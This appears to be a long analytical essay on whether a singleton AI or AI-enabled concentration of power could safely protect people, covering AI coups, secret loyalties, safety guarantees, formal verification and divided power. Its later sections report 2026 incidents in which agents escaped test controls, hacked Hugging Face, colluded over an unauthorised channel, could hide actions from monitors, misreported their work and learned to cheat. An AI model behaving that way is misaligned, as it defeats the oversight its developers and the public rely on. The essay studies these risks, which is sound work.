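A head of state could replace them with loyal machines, but the report also describes two less visible routes to power. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty. Testers might miss it, and the systems could pass it on to the successors they helped build. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup, break into computers and design weapons.

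The report recommends that developers make their systems refuse to help with coups, audit them for hidden loyalties and share access to the most powerful ones among several institutions. These measures would have to be in place before a coup succeeded, because nobody could enforce them afterwards. The argument also depends on a forecast that AI will be able to replace nearly everyone a ruler relies on. If he still needed a thousand technicians to keep his machines running, they could refuse to work for him.

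In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose this protection without anyone plotting against them. Governments have provided schools and extended voting rights partly because they needed educated workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing, governments would lose less by ignoring their citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians could come to depend on AI to draft and interpret laws that hardly anyone understood. People might remain rich and safe while losing almost all their influence. In the worst case, AI systems could outcompete people for land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities.

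The paper's comparisons include rentier states, which are funded mainly by income such as oil revenue rather than taxes. A government with enough oil money can buy the support of the army and a few powerful families and pay less attention to everyone else. But the evidence that oil makes governments less democratic is mixed. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed many countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

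The danger may also be greater than it is in oil states, because their rulers still fear revolt. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in early 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in spending, much of it on housing, jobs and benefits. His government hardly needed taxes from its citizens, but it still had a reason to please them. A ruler whose machines could stop any uprising would not have that reason either.

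*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This matters because a slow loss gives people time to act. Workers whom a government still needs could strike until it accepted legal limits on what it may automate. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would coordinate in time. They expect companies that profit from automation to use their growing wealth to influence politics, and governments to adopt AI because they fear falling behind other countries. A singleton would remove the pressure from other countries, which counts in its favour, but it would not restore the influence people had when governments needed them.

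### Following a ruler nobody can check

If the AI itself rules, Raz gives the most promising argument for obeying it, since an AI with excellent judgement might pass his test on almost every subject. But people would still need a way to check whether its judgement was as good as it seemed.

Marta can check the militia's scouts by counting how often raiders appear after a warning. If a singleton announced that it had stopped 8,000 attempts to destroy cities last year, the survival of every city wouldn't confirm the claim, because the cities would also have survived if nobody had attacked them. Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that people can apply Raz's test only if they can compare what happened under the authority with what would have happened without it. A very capable AI could change the world so much that this comparison became guesswork,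 and it could influence the figures people used to judge it. Voters can compare their central bank's record with inflation abroad, but a singleton has no foreign equivalent.

The AI that Rost considers has much narrower legal powers than a singleton. Its constitution limits it to a particular task, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. Human institutions may override or dissolve it, and must regularly decide whether to renew its authority. Rost assumes that the AI tries to do its job, and applies six tests to existing institutions and then to the AI.

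| Test | Existing example | Problem with a far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | An algorithm that advised judges on sentencing | People may be unable to follow its reasons |
| Accountability | Central banks | Overseers cannot judge its explanations or results for themselves |
| Correction and shutdown | Roman dictators, who had a six-month limit | It may be able to resist |
| Freedom from domination | The European Commission | The gap in ability gives it power that nobody can contest |
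| Limits on its tasks | National parliaments' objections to European Union laws | It does so well that people give it more to do |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everyone depends on one system |

Rost thinks that better institutions might solve the problems with limits and resilience, and that technical research might solve those with accountability and correction. But legitimacy and freedom from domination would require new political theory, because existing theories assume that rulers and subjects have roughly comparable minds.

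The checks on such an AI might also fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor, and the government can eventually appoint someone else. These checks work separately because the overseers can judge the bank's performance for themselves. If the AI's overseers could not judge its performance, they would learn little by questioning it and would not know whether to replace it.

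Rost separates reasoning that is hidden because people lack the tools to read it from reasoning that no human mind could follow even with perfect tools. Only the second would be a permanent problem, and Rost expects it in any system that governs better because it thinks in ways people cannot. This may be too pessimistic. A chess player who would never have found a computer's move can often see why it works when the computer shows what follows, and many mathematical proofs are much easier to check than to find. But an AI that arrests someone for an attack he has not yet made cannot show in this way that it was right, because the arrest prevents anyone from seeing whether he would have gone through with it.

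Critics might object that an AI defined as far beyond human abilities is bound to fail tests from democratic theory. Rost replies that the same tests give varied results for existing institutions. The tests can therefore distinguish between human institutions, but the AI still fails largely because of how it is defined. The finding that the checks on the AI would fail together is more useful, because it can apply to less capable AI systems whose overseers fall behind.

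### Five theories of the social contract

In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) ask whether how governments and companies now use AI meets the standards of five social contract theorists. They treat AI as a tool that officials and companies use to exercise power, rather than as a ruler. Such tools include software that screens immigrants or decides who gets welfare payments. The last column of the table extends their approach to a singleton AI.

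| Theorist | What legitimate rule requires | Problem Chung and Schiff find with AI today | Whether a singleton AI could meet the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Keeping order | The theory overlooks harms that are neither violent nor visible | Yes, if it keeps the peace |
| Locke | Protecting rights, with the consent of people who can leave | People cannot realistically avoid public services that use AI | Not through tacit consent, since nobody can leave |
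| Rousseau | Laws that citizens make for themselves | Technical systems set rules without involving citizens | Only if people really decide its rules |
| Rawls | Fair rules, with reasons that free and equal citizens can accept | Opaque systems hide bias and the reasons for decisions | Only if people can follow its reasons |
| Nozick | Respecting rights and voluntary agreements | The theory overlooks companies' power over jobs and credit | Only if it violates nobody's rights |

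Hobbes's standard is the easiest for a singleton AI to meet because he asked so little of rulers. Chung and Schiff think all five theories are incomplete. They propose a combination in which someone is clearly responsible for each decision, and people have rights, a say in the rules, fair treatment and protection from coercion. They credit Hobbes with the demand for accountability, although his sovereign answered to no subject. The combination is a sensible standard for a welfare office because a court can order the office to reopen a case, but no court could make a singleton obey such an order.

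### A protector without greed, fear or heirs

An AI might lack some of the motives that make human rulers dangerous. Stalin feared plots in his army, and the purge he began in 1937 killed three of his five marshals. A singleton AI would have no coup to fear, no relatives to enrich and no heir to quarrel with. Bostrom also warned against assuming that a singleton must share the faults of large bureaucracies, such as rigidity, micromanagement and a tendency to expand their own powers.

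Locke compared absolute rulers to lions, but lions attack because they are hungry. An AI without greed or fear might have no reason to attack anyone, which partly answers his comparison. People would still have to be sure that the AI lacked these motives and would never acquire others just as harmful. It would also need a positive reason to protect them. This argument does not apply to people who rule through AI, because a president with perfectly obedient machines can still grow old, become frightened and want to leave everything to his son.

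The most attractive version of a singleton AI is Bostrom's almost undetectable enforcer of a few background conditions. Suppose it only prevents people from building weapons that could destroy a city. Whenever someone tries, a part fails or a delivery never arrives. It collects no taxes and gives no orders, so the question of whether people should obey it hardly arises. Hobbes thought that a ruler properly reigns only by giving commands and promising rewards or threatening punishments, so he called God's power over stones and animals a kingdom only metaphorically. People would live under this enforcer much as they live with gravity, which they have no duty to obey.

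Even so, an enforcer of only a few rules would need enormous power. To stop every bomb, it would have to watch every workshop, and it could then stop almost anything else made there. Pettit would call this domination even if the enforcer never used its power for any other purpose.

Its list of tasks might also grow, for reasons Rost describes. People who had seen it stop every bomb might vote to let it prevent ordinary murders too. It might exceed its authority during a pandemic and save so many lives that voters approved afterwards. The limits of its original task are also unclear. If hungry countries were more likely to build bombs, preventing bombs could come to include managing farms. Voters might have good reasons to approve each extension and still end up with an AI running most of the government without ever choosing that.

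## What a guarantee of safety would require

Nobody could dismiss a singleton the way a town can dismiss a bad night watch, even if voters had approved the singleton's powers step by step. People would therefore need to know in advance how safe they would be under it and for how long. What counts as a good enough answer depends on the kind of guarantee they need.

### How strong a guarantee the argument needs

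Suppose an engineer offers the five towns an AI system to replace the general. Like the general, she could offer an absolute guarantee that it will never fail, a probabilistic guarantee that it is unlikely to fail, or a guarantee that holds only under stated conditions.

A guarantee can also be both probabilistic and conditional. She might promise at most a 1% chance of failure in the next century if the system's sensors keep working. Her promise doesn't cover what happens if they break. If there is a 20% chance of that during the century, the towns can count only on the total risk being below about 21%, nearly all of it from sensor failure.

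Hobbes's argument does not require an absolute guarantee of safety, because he compared life under government with life in a state of war. Someone who faces a 2% chance of a violent death each year without a protector, and 0.5% with one, has good reason to submit. She also doesn't need a promise that the protection will last, because if it stops, her duty to obey ends and she can look for another protector.

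If nobody will ever be able to remove the controller, the towns need much more from it than a safer year, because they would be choosing for their grandchildren too. The delivery premise, that the controller will go on supplying security, then requires a probabilistic guarantee covering the whole period in which nobody can undo the choice. Any conditions attached to that guarantee must be likely to hold for just as long. A promise of safety for as long as the controller means well would be useless, since the towns are worried partly about its future intentions.

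### The arithmetic of permanence

Suppose a controller has a 0.1% chance each year of failing irreversibly, either because it turns on its subjects or because someone who commands it does. Its chance of lasting *n* years without such a failure is 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 90% for a century, 37% for 1,000 years, and 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 years.

The yearly risk might also change. If *p*₁ is the chance of failure in the first year, *p*₂ the chance in the second year for a controller that survived the first, and so on, the chance of never failing is the infinite product (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × (1 − *p*₃) × ….

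| Yearly chance of irreversible failure | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 1% at first, halving every year until it sticks at 0.01% | 97% | 89% | 0 |
| 1% divided by the number of the year (1%, 0.5%, 0.33% and so on) | 95% | 93% | 0 |
| 1% at first, halving every year | 98% | 98% | 98% |

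Only the risks in the last row shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. They add up to 2% (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on), and the chance of ever failing is at most that sum. In the other rows the sum grows without limit, so the chance of lasting for ever is zero. This is because the chance of surviving a year with risk *p* is 1 − *p*, which is never greater than *e* to the power −*p*, so the chance of surviving every year is at most *e* to the power of minus the sum.

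The third row shows why "for ever" can be a misleading standard. Those risks also add up to infinity, but so slowly that the controller would have an 87% chance of lasting a million years and a 50% chance of lasting about 10³⁰ years. In practice, the sum matters only over the period people care about. The second row is probably more realistic, since some dangers, such as a freak solar storm or a rare software fault, may never shrink below a certain level. With a leftover risk of 0.01% a year, this controller would have only a 36% chance of surviving 10,000 years.

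An estimate of risk can fall because someone repairs faults, or only because people learn more. Suppose the towns think it equally likely that the new system is completely safe and that it has a 10% chance of failing each year. If it lasts fifty years, they can be more than 99% confident that it is safe, because a dangerous system had only about a 0.5% chance of lasting that long. Their estimate of the yearly risk has fallen from 5% to about 0.05%, although nobody has repaired anything. But to learn this, they had to accept about a 50% chance of disaster. A good record would also mislead them if the system behaved well only while people could still stop it.

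A track record alone can't establish a very low risk in a reasonable time. It would take about 3,000 years without a failure to be 95% confident that the yearly risk is below 0.1%. Aircraft makers avoid this problem by flying thousands of similar planes at once. But there can be only one singleton at a time, and tests of smaller copies would not show how the system would behave once it had no rivals.

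### Why no test works for every program

Mathematical proof might provide evidence of safety that experience can't. Engineers already prove that some programs, including ones that schedule trains, will do what they should. But *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that nobody could prove this about a superintelligence.

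Their proof relies on a result about whether programs finish. Some programs eventually stop, while others run for ever, perhaps stuck in a loop. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can work out, in a finite time, whether a program will stop for every possible program and input. Mathematicians call a yes-or-no question undecidable when no procedure can answer every case correctly.

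If someone had a perfect harm test, which could always determine whether running a program would hurt people, they could use it to determine whether any program T finishes. They would write a second program that runs T in isolation from the outside world and then, if T finishes, hurts people. The second program would hurt people only if T finishes, so testing it for harm would show whether T finishes. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every T, so a perfect harm test cannot exist.

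The argument is sound, but it rules out only a test that works for every program. Engineers choosing a protector do not need such a test. They could accept a program that came with a proof of its safety and reject all others, although they would turn away some safe ones. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), which is very pessimistic about controlling advanced systems, accepts that people can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses.

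Alfonseca and colleagues showed how hard such questions are with the example of extremely simple imaginary computers that have only five internal states. They reported that nobody had been able to prove whether about 40 of these machines would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every five-state case, and a computer checked the proof. That leaves the general question undecidable. Some six-state cases are also still unsolved, so a proof for one particular system may exist and be out of reach.

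Alfonseca and colleagues thought that proofs could not help with a superintelligence, because it would have to be able to run any program and would take the state of the whole world as its input. That would make a proof extremely difficult, but not impossible. A programmer can write a simple, provably correct calculator in a language that also allows hopelessly complicated programs. Similarly, a machine able to run any program could have a checker that let it run only the ones with proofs.

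Yampolskiy concluded that the best anyone can hope for is "Safer AI", never AI that is 100% safe, and that this is not enough when human survival is at stake. He is probably right that no one can absolutely guarantee the safety of a machine that acts in the physical world. But people run some risk of extinction without a singleton too, so his standard would rule out every arrangement.

### Proving that one system is safe

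*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to give particular AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee. The method has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

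Suppose an AI system operates the floodgates above one of the five towns. The world model would consist of equations for rainfall, the river and the gates. The specification might be that the chance of water reaching the market square in any year stays below 1 in 10,000. The verifier would check that the system's control of the gates keeps the risk below that limit for every pattern of rain in the model. If nobody could find a complete proof, the verifier might still provide an upper bound on the risk, or an estimate of that bound that improved with more computing time.

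Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide this much confidence. OpenAI's testers spent months examining ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A deceptive system might detect that it was being tested and behave well until the test ended. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as evidence that theory helps. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper understanding of engineering later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% a decade. Even at a failure rate of 0.4% a decade, a controller would have only a 67% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

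The main objection is that a proof covers only the world in the model. If the engineers forgot that ice can jam the gates, the square can flood even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues make three replies. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a system with a proof will meet its specification over *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. They also argue that an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably only in a world that someone can model accurately. Finally, they point out that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

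The last reply is the most convincing, because engineers who have to write down the gates' working temperatures may well think of ice. The first reply still faces the problem that small risks accumulate over time. With a one-in-a-million chance of error each day, the formula guarantees only a 69% chance of meeting the specification for 1,000 years, and few people would claim to know the world that well. The second reply shows that an accurate model is possible, but not that people could understand it. An AI might predict the world very well using methods its overseers could not follow, so they would have to take the model on trust.

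A model for a singleton would also have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to understand. They suggest that the model could instead list the ways each person might act, and that the verifier could check the system against all of them. This would work well for a self-driving car, which can slow down if a pedestrian might step into the road. But a ruler has to deal with millions of people who react to its decisions and to one another. If its actions had to be safe whatever those people did, the verifier would probably approve very few of them.

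Specifications are also harder to write for a protector than for a floodgate, because a protector must sometimes use force against some people to save others. A rule against ever harming anyone would stop it from arresting a man who was about to poison a reservoir, while a rule that allowed necessary harm would depend on somebody's definition of "necessary". Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a scale of specifications whose highest level would describe everything people might want in every situation. Nobody is close to writing such a specification, and people disagree about what they want.

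Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, began funding research on this approach in 2024, but the leading developers still relied mainly on other methods in 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described several layers of protection, including isolated test environments, monitoring and training intended to produce good behaviour. Such layers may greatly reduce the risk, but they do not provide the kind of proof that Dalrymple and colleagues want.

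### Whether a singleton could be fully secure or stay united

Bostrom defines a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy. In *Singletons and universal inevitable threats*, the blogger bternarytau (2018) argues that perhaps no agency could meet this definition, because some dangers may destroy every possible agency whatever it does. The most likely example is the end of the universe, perhaps when no usable energy is left to run a mind or a machine. A natural physical event could also conceivably change the laws of nature and destroy everything in its path.

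If any such danger exists, nobody can guarantee safety for ever. But this is a weak objection to a singleton, since the same event would destroy every alternative too. The towns would also have little reason to turn down a protector that was certain to last only a few billion years.

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* makes the more serious argument that a singleton would break up from within. Any large ruling system needs specialised parts, such as one that runs factories and another that runs the police, and these parts compete for resources. Outside rivals normally force them to cooperate, but a singleton has none. Its values might also stop making sense as it changed the world. For instance, a rule to protect "every person" would become unclear if people could copy their minds into computers.

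Palladium adds a mathematical reason. Before building an improved version of itself, a singleton would want to be sure it could trust the new version's reasoning. But results in logic by Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb imply that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that relied only on formal proof could not fully certify even an exact copy of its own reasoning. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years looking for a design that would avoid such problems but did not find one.

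Like Turing's result, this rules out complete certainty but not high confidence. People trust their own reasoning without being able to prove it is sound, and engineers could test a new version before handing anything over to it. The political half of the argument is stronger because it has historical examples. The Mongol Empire had no equal in the 1250s, and it broke into four rival parts after its ruler died in 1259. But Mongol princes had separate families and ambitions, whereas the parts of an AI could be copies of one program with the same goals.

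Palladium treats the break-up of singletons as fairly good news, since no single set of values could then rule for ever. But a break-up would endanger anyone who had relied on a singleton for safety. If the police system and the factory system went to war, the people of the five towns would not regain control, and they would be caught in the fighting without weapons.

### What developers could control in 2026

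Nobody has built a singleton, but reports from 2026 show how well AI developers could control much weaker systems. In July, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability with some of their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

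OpenAI asked two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that their analysis covered only the events of 7 to 13 July. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had joined the attack and coordinated it through an unauthorised message board. This is a small piece of evidence against Palladium's prediction, since hundreds of similar systems cooperated, though only for a few days and on a single project.

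The incident involved every kind of failure that can ruin a protector. The barriers were too weak. The models also acted in ways that conflicted with the goals of their assigned tasks, and OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). People made mistakes too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

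Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that its models, like OpenAI's, had breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

In September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another of its research models gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents attack its defences, which exposed flaws it had not known about. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. It adds that METR and Redwood had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told both organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production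 safeguards, but they had not verified this.

The same month, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to an extract in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had and had not done, and at asking for permission before pushing ahead with tasks.

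These cases matter to the delivery premise because the companies most likely to build a singleton AI are probably those that build today's leading systems. If they cannot reliably keep a model inside a test, they have no basis for promising that a far more capable one would protect people for 1,000 years. OpenAI accepts part of this, writing in November that "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". A lasting guarantee also needs risks that keep falling, but GPT-6.1 Astra was worse here than the model before it.

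These incidents do not settle whether a future system could be safe. Some happened in tests that made dangerous behaviour more likely, and nobody has published how many similar tests passed without trouble, so the incidents don't yield a failure rate. Researchers may also find much better methods before anyone can build a singleton. After each incident, OpenAI could investigate, repair the damage and try again. Technologies often become safer this way. Airlines, for example, became very safe partly because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers corrected the faults. But an irreversible failure by a singleton would leave people unable to act on what they learned from it.

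### Safety cases and limits on superintelligence

OpenAI responded partly by adopting safety cases, which engineers have long used for dangerous industrial systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case is therefore a conditional guarantee, because its argument may no longer hold if the context changes. For a company's coding assistant, the context might be one office network where a person approves each change. For a singleton, it would be the whole world, including every change the singleton made to it.

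OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in September, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It admitted that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because AI models develop new behaviour at each level of capability.

On 30 November the company went further and proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may surpass people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), its reason was that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. If so, the friendly superintelligence that Torres hoped would protect everyone might be too capable for anyone to check or correct, even if its makers had given it the right goals.

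OpenAI's proposal would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they crossed each new threshold of capability. The first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by how accurately a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

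All these measures depend on people being able to stop an AI system. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI has built a control system that can halt the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order. An AI system that was a singleton could, by definition, prevent such an order from taking effect.

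## Whether divided power protects better

Nobody could correct a singleton that failed. Several protectors could correct one another, but any of them could also start a fight. Whether people are safer with more protectors depends largely on how much damage a single protector can do.

### Three guardians at a reservoir

Suppose three guardians watch the reservoir that supplies the five towns. Each has a 1% chance of failing in any year, independently of the others. If any one of them can stop a poisoner, the water is in danger only when all three fail together. The chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million a year.

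Now suppose that the danger comes from the guardians. Each has a key to the reservoir, and a guardian who fails poisons the water. The towns are safe only if all three stay honest, and the chance of that is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%. The towns therefore face about a 3% chance of disaster each year, three times the risk with a single guardian.

The one-in-a-million figure also depends on the guardians sharing no weakness. Suppose they all take orders from the same messenger, and there is a 0.1% chance each year that an enemy bribes him. His false orders could send all three home or trick them into pouring poison into the water. The table shows what happens if each guardian's total risk of failing stays at 1%.

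| What it takes to cause a disaster | Yearly chance if failures are independent | Yearly chance with the shared messenger |
|---|---|---|
| A single guardian fails | 1% | 1% |
| All three fail | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| At least two of the three fail | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| At least one of the three fails | 3% | 2.8% |

The messenger limits how far adding guardians can reduce the risk that they all fail. A hundred guardians who listened to him would still have at least a 0.1% chance of failing together each year. Over a century, the chance is about 10%, compared with one in 10,000 for three independent guardians.

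Most real protectors can both prevent disasters and cause them, since a soldier who can stop an attack can also make one. Rules can sometimes separate these abilities. In October 1962, American warships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. It carried a nuclear torpedo, and one crew member later said the captain wanted to fire it. Three officers reportedly had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Historians dispute parts of the story, but a rule like this makes a rash attack much less likely, though it also allows one frightened officer to prevent a justified attack.

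### Why separate protectors fail together

In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities worked independently to write 27 versions of the same anti-missile program, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than if their failures had been independent.

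AI systems seem to have a similar weakness. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

AI guardians could also share bad motives. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If three companies train their systems this way, a town that buys one guardian from each may find the same flaw in all three.

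### Dividing power inside one state

James Madison wrote in *Federalist No. 51* (1788) that a government must first be able to control the governed and must then control itself. He proposed dividing its powers among officials who had the means and the motive to resist each other. Suppose a state can imprison a farmer only if a legislature has banned what he did, a prosecutor charges him and a court convicts him. Any of the three can prevent a wrongful imprisonment but can also let an arsonist go free.

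The officials can share a flaw too. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that American politicians often care more about their party than about their branch of government. When one party controls both Congress and the presidency, two of the branches Madison expected to check each other may share the same loyalty. In Germany in March 1933, parliament voted to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. Stormtroopers had filled the building, and the police had already arrested many Communist members. The constitution divided power, but one movement had intimidated or captured nearly everyone who was supposed to resist.

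Divided power has also restrained a powerful ruler. In 1974 the Supreme Court ordered President Nixon to hand over recordings that showed he had helped to obstruct a criminal investigation. He obeyed, although the court had no army, and resigned about two weeks later when leaders of his own party told him Congress would remove him. Nixon needed other people's cooperation to stay in office, but a ruler with obedient machines might not.

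### Mutual restraint among armed states

Deudney wanted separate armed units to restrain one another without any of them ruling the rest. His main historical model in *Bounding Power* was the United States between 1787 and 1861, when the states kept their own militias and the federal army was small. Madison estimated in *Federalist No. 46* that the country could support a federal army of at most 30,000 men, who would face nearly half a million militiamen. The federal government could therefore help defend the states against foreign enemies, but would have struggled to conquer them all.

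This arrangement lasted for more than seventy years before it collapsed into a civil war that killed over 600,000 soldiers. It also did nothing for the nearly four million people enslaved by 1860, because the states it protected from one another were free to oppress them. Militias helped put down slave revolts. Mutual restraint can protect the participating units from one another, but the people inside each unit still need protection from their own rulers.

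For nuclear weapons, Deudney favoured deep arms control. Two countries might, for example, store their warheads a hundred miles from their missiles, with each keeping inspectors at the other's stores. Either country could still start a nuclear war, but only after days of visible preparation, during which the other could respond. A frightened president would also have time to discover that a warning of attack was false.

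Mutual restraint becomes harder to maintain as weapons become scarcer, because cheating becomes more rewarding. Twenty hidden warheads would hardly matter if both sides had thousands, but could be decisive if the other side had none. Restraint is therefore easier to maintain if each side keeps enough force to make a small secret stockpile useless, but this also leaves each side able to cause a disaster.

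### An alliance of AI agents

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) proposes a similar arrangement for AI systems. He expects competition to favour selfish agents, because companies and armies will adopt whatever works best, and an agent willing to break rules has more options than one that is not. His remedy is an "AI Leviathan", an alliance of many AI agents that would act together, with human help, against any agent that tried to seize power.

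The model comes from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male eats first and mates with whichever females he chooses. Human groups can resist a dominant male because several weaker people can combine against him, and weapons make his strength matter less. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy. Hendrycks's Leviathan is quite unlike the ruler in Hobbes's *Leviathan*, since its members would keep the ability to resist one another.

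Hendrycks argues that divided power can succeed only if no agent is stronger than all the others combined. Nine agents with a strength of 1 each can together restrain a tenth with a strength of 8, but not one with a strength of 10. He warns that power is often highly concentrated, citing a claim that eight billionaires owned as much as the poorest half of humanity. An alliance could also fail against an agent below that limit. If the agent with a strength of 8 won over one of the nine, the pair would be stronger than the remaining eight.

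His other main worry is that the agents might collude against people. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated without permission in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so this worry is not just theoretical. The New Indian Express' *What Big Tech refused to learn from Bob and Alice* reports that OpenAI concluded its training had accidentally rewarded the models for cheating and communicating with one another. Those agents all came from one company, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of how agents built by rivals for different purposes would act.

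Hendrycks thinks people might prevent collusion among AI agents if the agents needed them, much as corals and the algae inside them need each other. But he admits that people would have little to offer advanced AIs. Developers could design agents that work properly only while people are doing well, though he expects competition to eventually favour agents that escape this dependence. He concludes only that a group of AIs with differing goals could plausibly be less dangerous than one powerful AI. That seems right as long as the members remain roughly equal and their goals really differ.

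### Peace through threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply the idea of mutual restraint to states racing to build superintelligence. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems likely to give one state control over the others, or to escape its makers' control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Rivals might secretly corrupt a system's training, then launch cyberattacks and finally bomb its data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to attempt a monopoly.

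In the reservoir example, MAIM is meant to let any one state prevent a disaster. This works only if sabotage can stop a project. Suppose three rivals each have an independent 50% chance of finding and disabling a project in time. The project then has a one-in-eight chance of surviving. But if its government rebuilds it after each attack, the chance that at least one of four attempts to build it succeeds is 41%.

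*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this one of its main objections. It points out that developers can restart training from a saved copy, and that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably hit only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. It also describes war games in which the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's projects. In the games its author had seen, sabotage slowed the projects but never stopped one. These games reflect their designers' assumptions, so they are weak evidence about what real attacks could do.

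States also need to see what their rivals are doing. Progress towards AI that can do its own research may be gradual, so no single step would clearly justify an attack. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MAIM largely requires security tight enough to keep an AI system away from terrorists but loose enough for foreign governments to spy on it and sabotage it. Few companies could deliberately aim for that. Inspections would help, but as MIRI notes, a state might have to threaten an attack to get inspectors in, before it knew whether a target existed.

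The political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND argued that the threat to destroy a state's project may give a determined government little reason to stop, because it would lose the project either way. To make the government lose more, rivals would have to attack something else, such as its power stations, which could easily start a war.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. States would fear and attack each other's projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Clear warnings, inspections and gradually harsher responses would at least make their behaviour more predictable. They also argue that large data centres are hard to hide, and that spending heavily to protect them would leave a state less money for research. In their view, the threat needs to work only for some years, until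 states can agree on something more stable.

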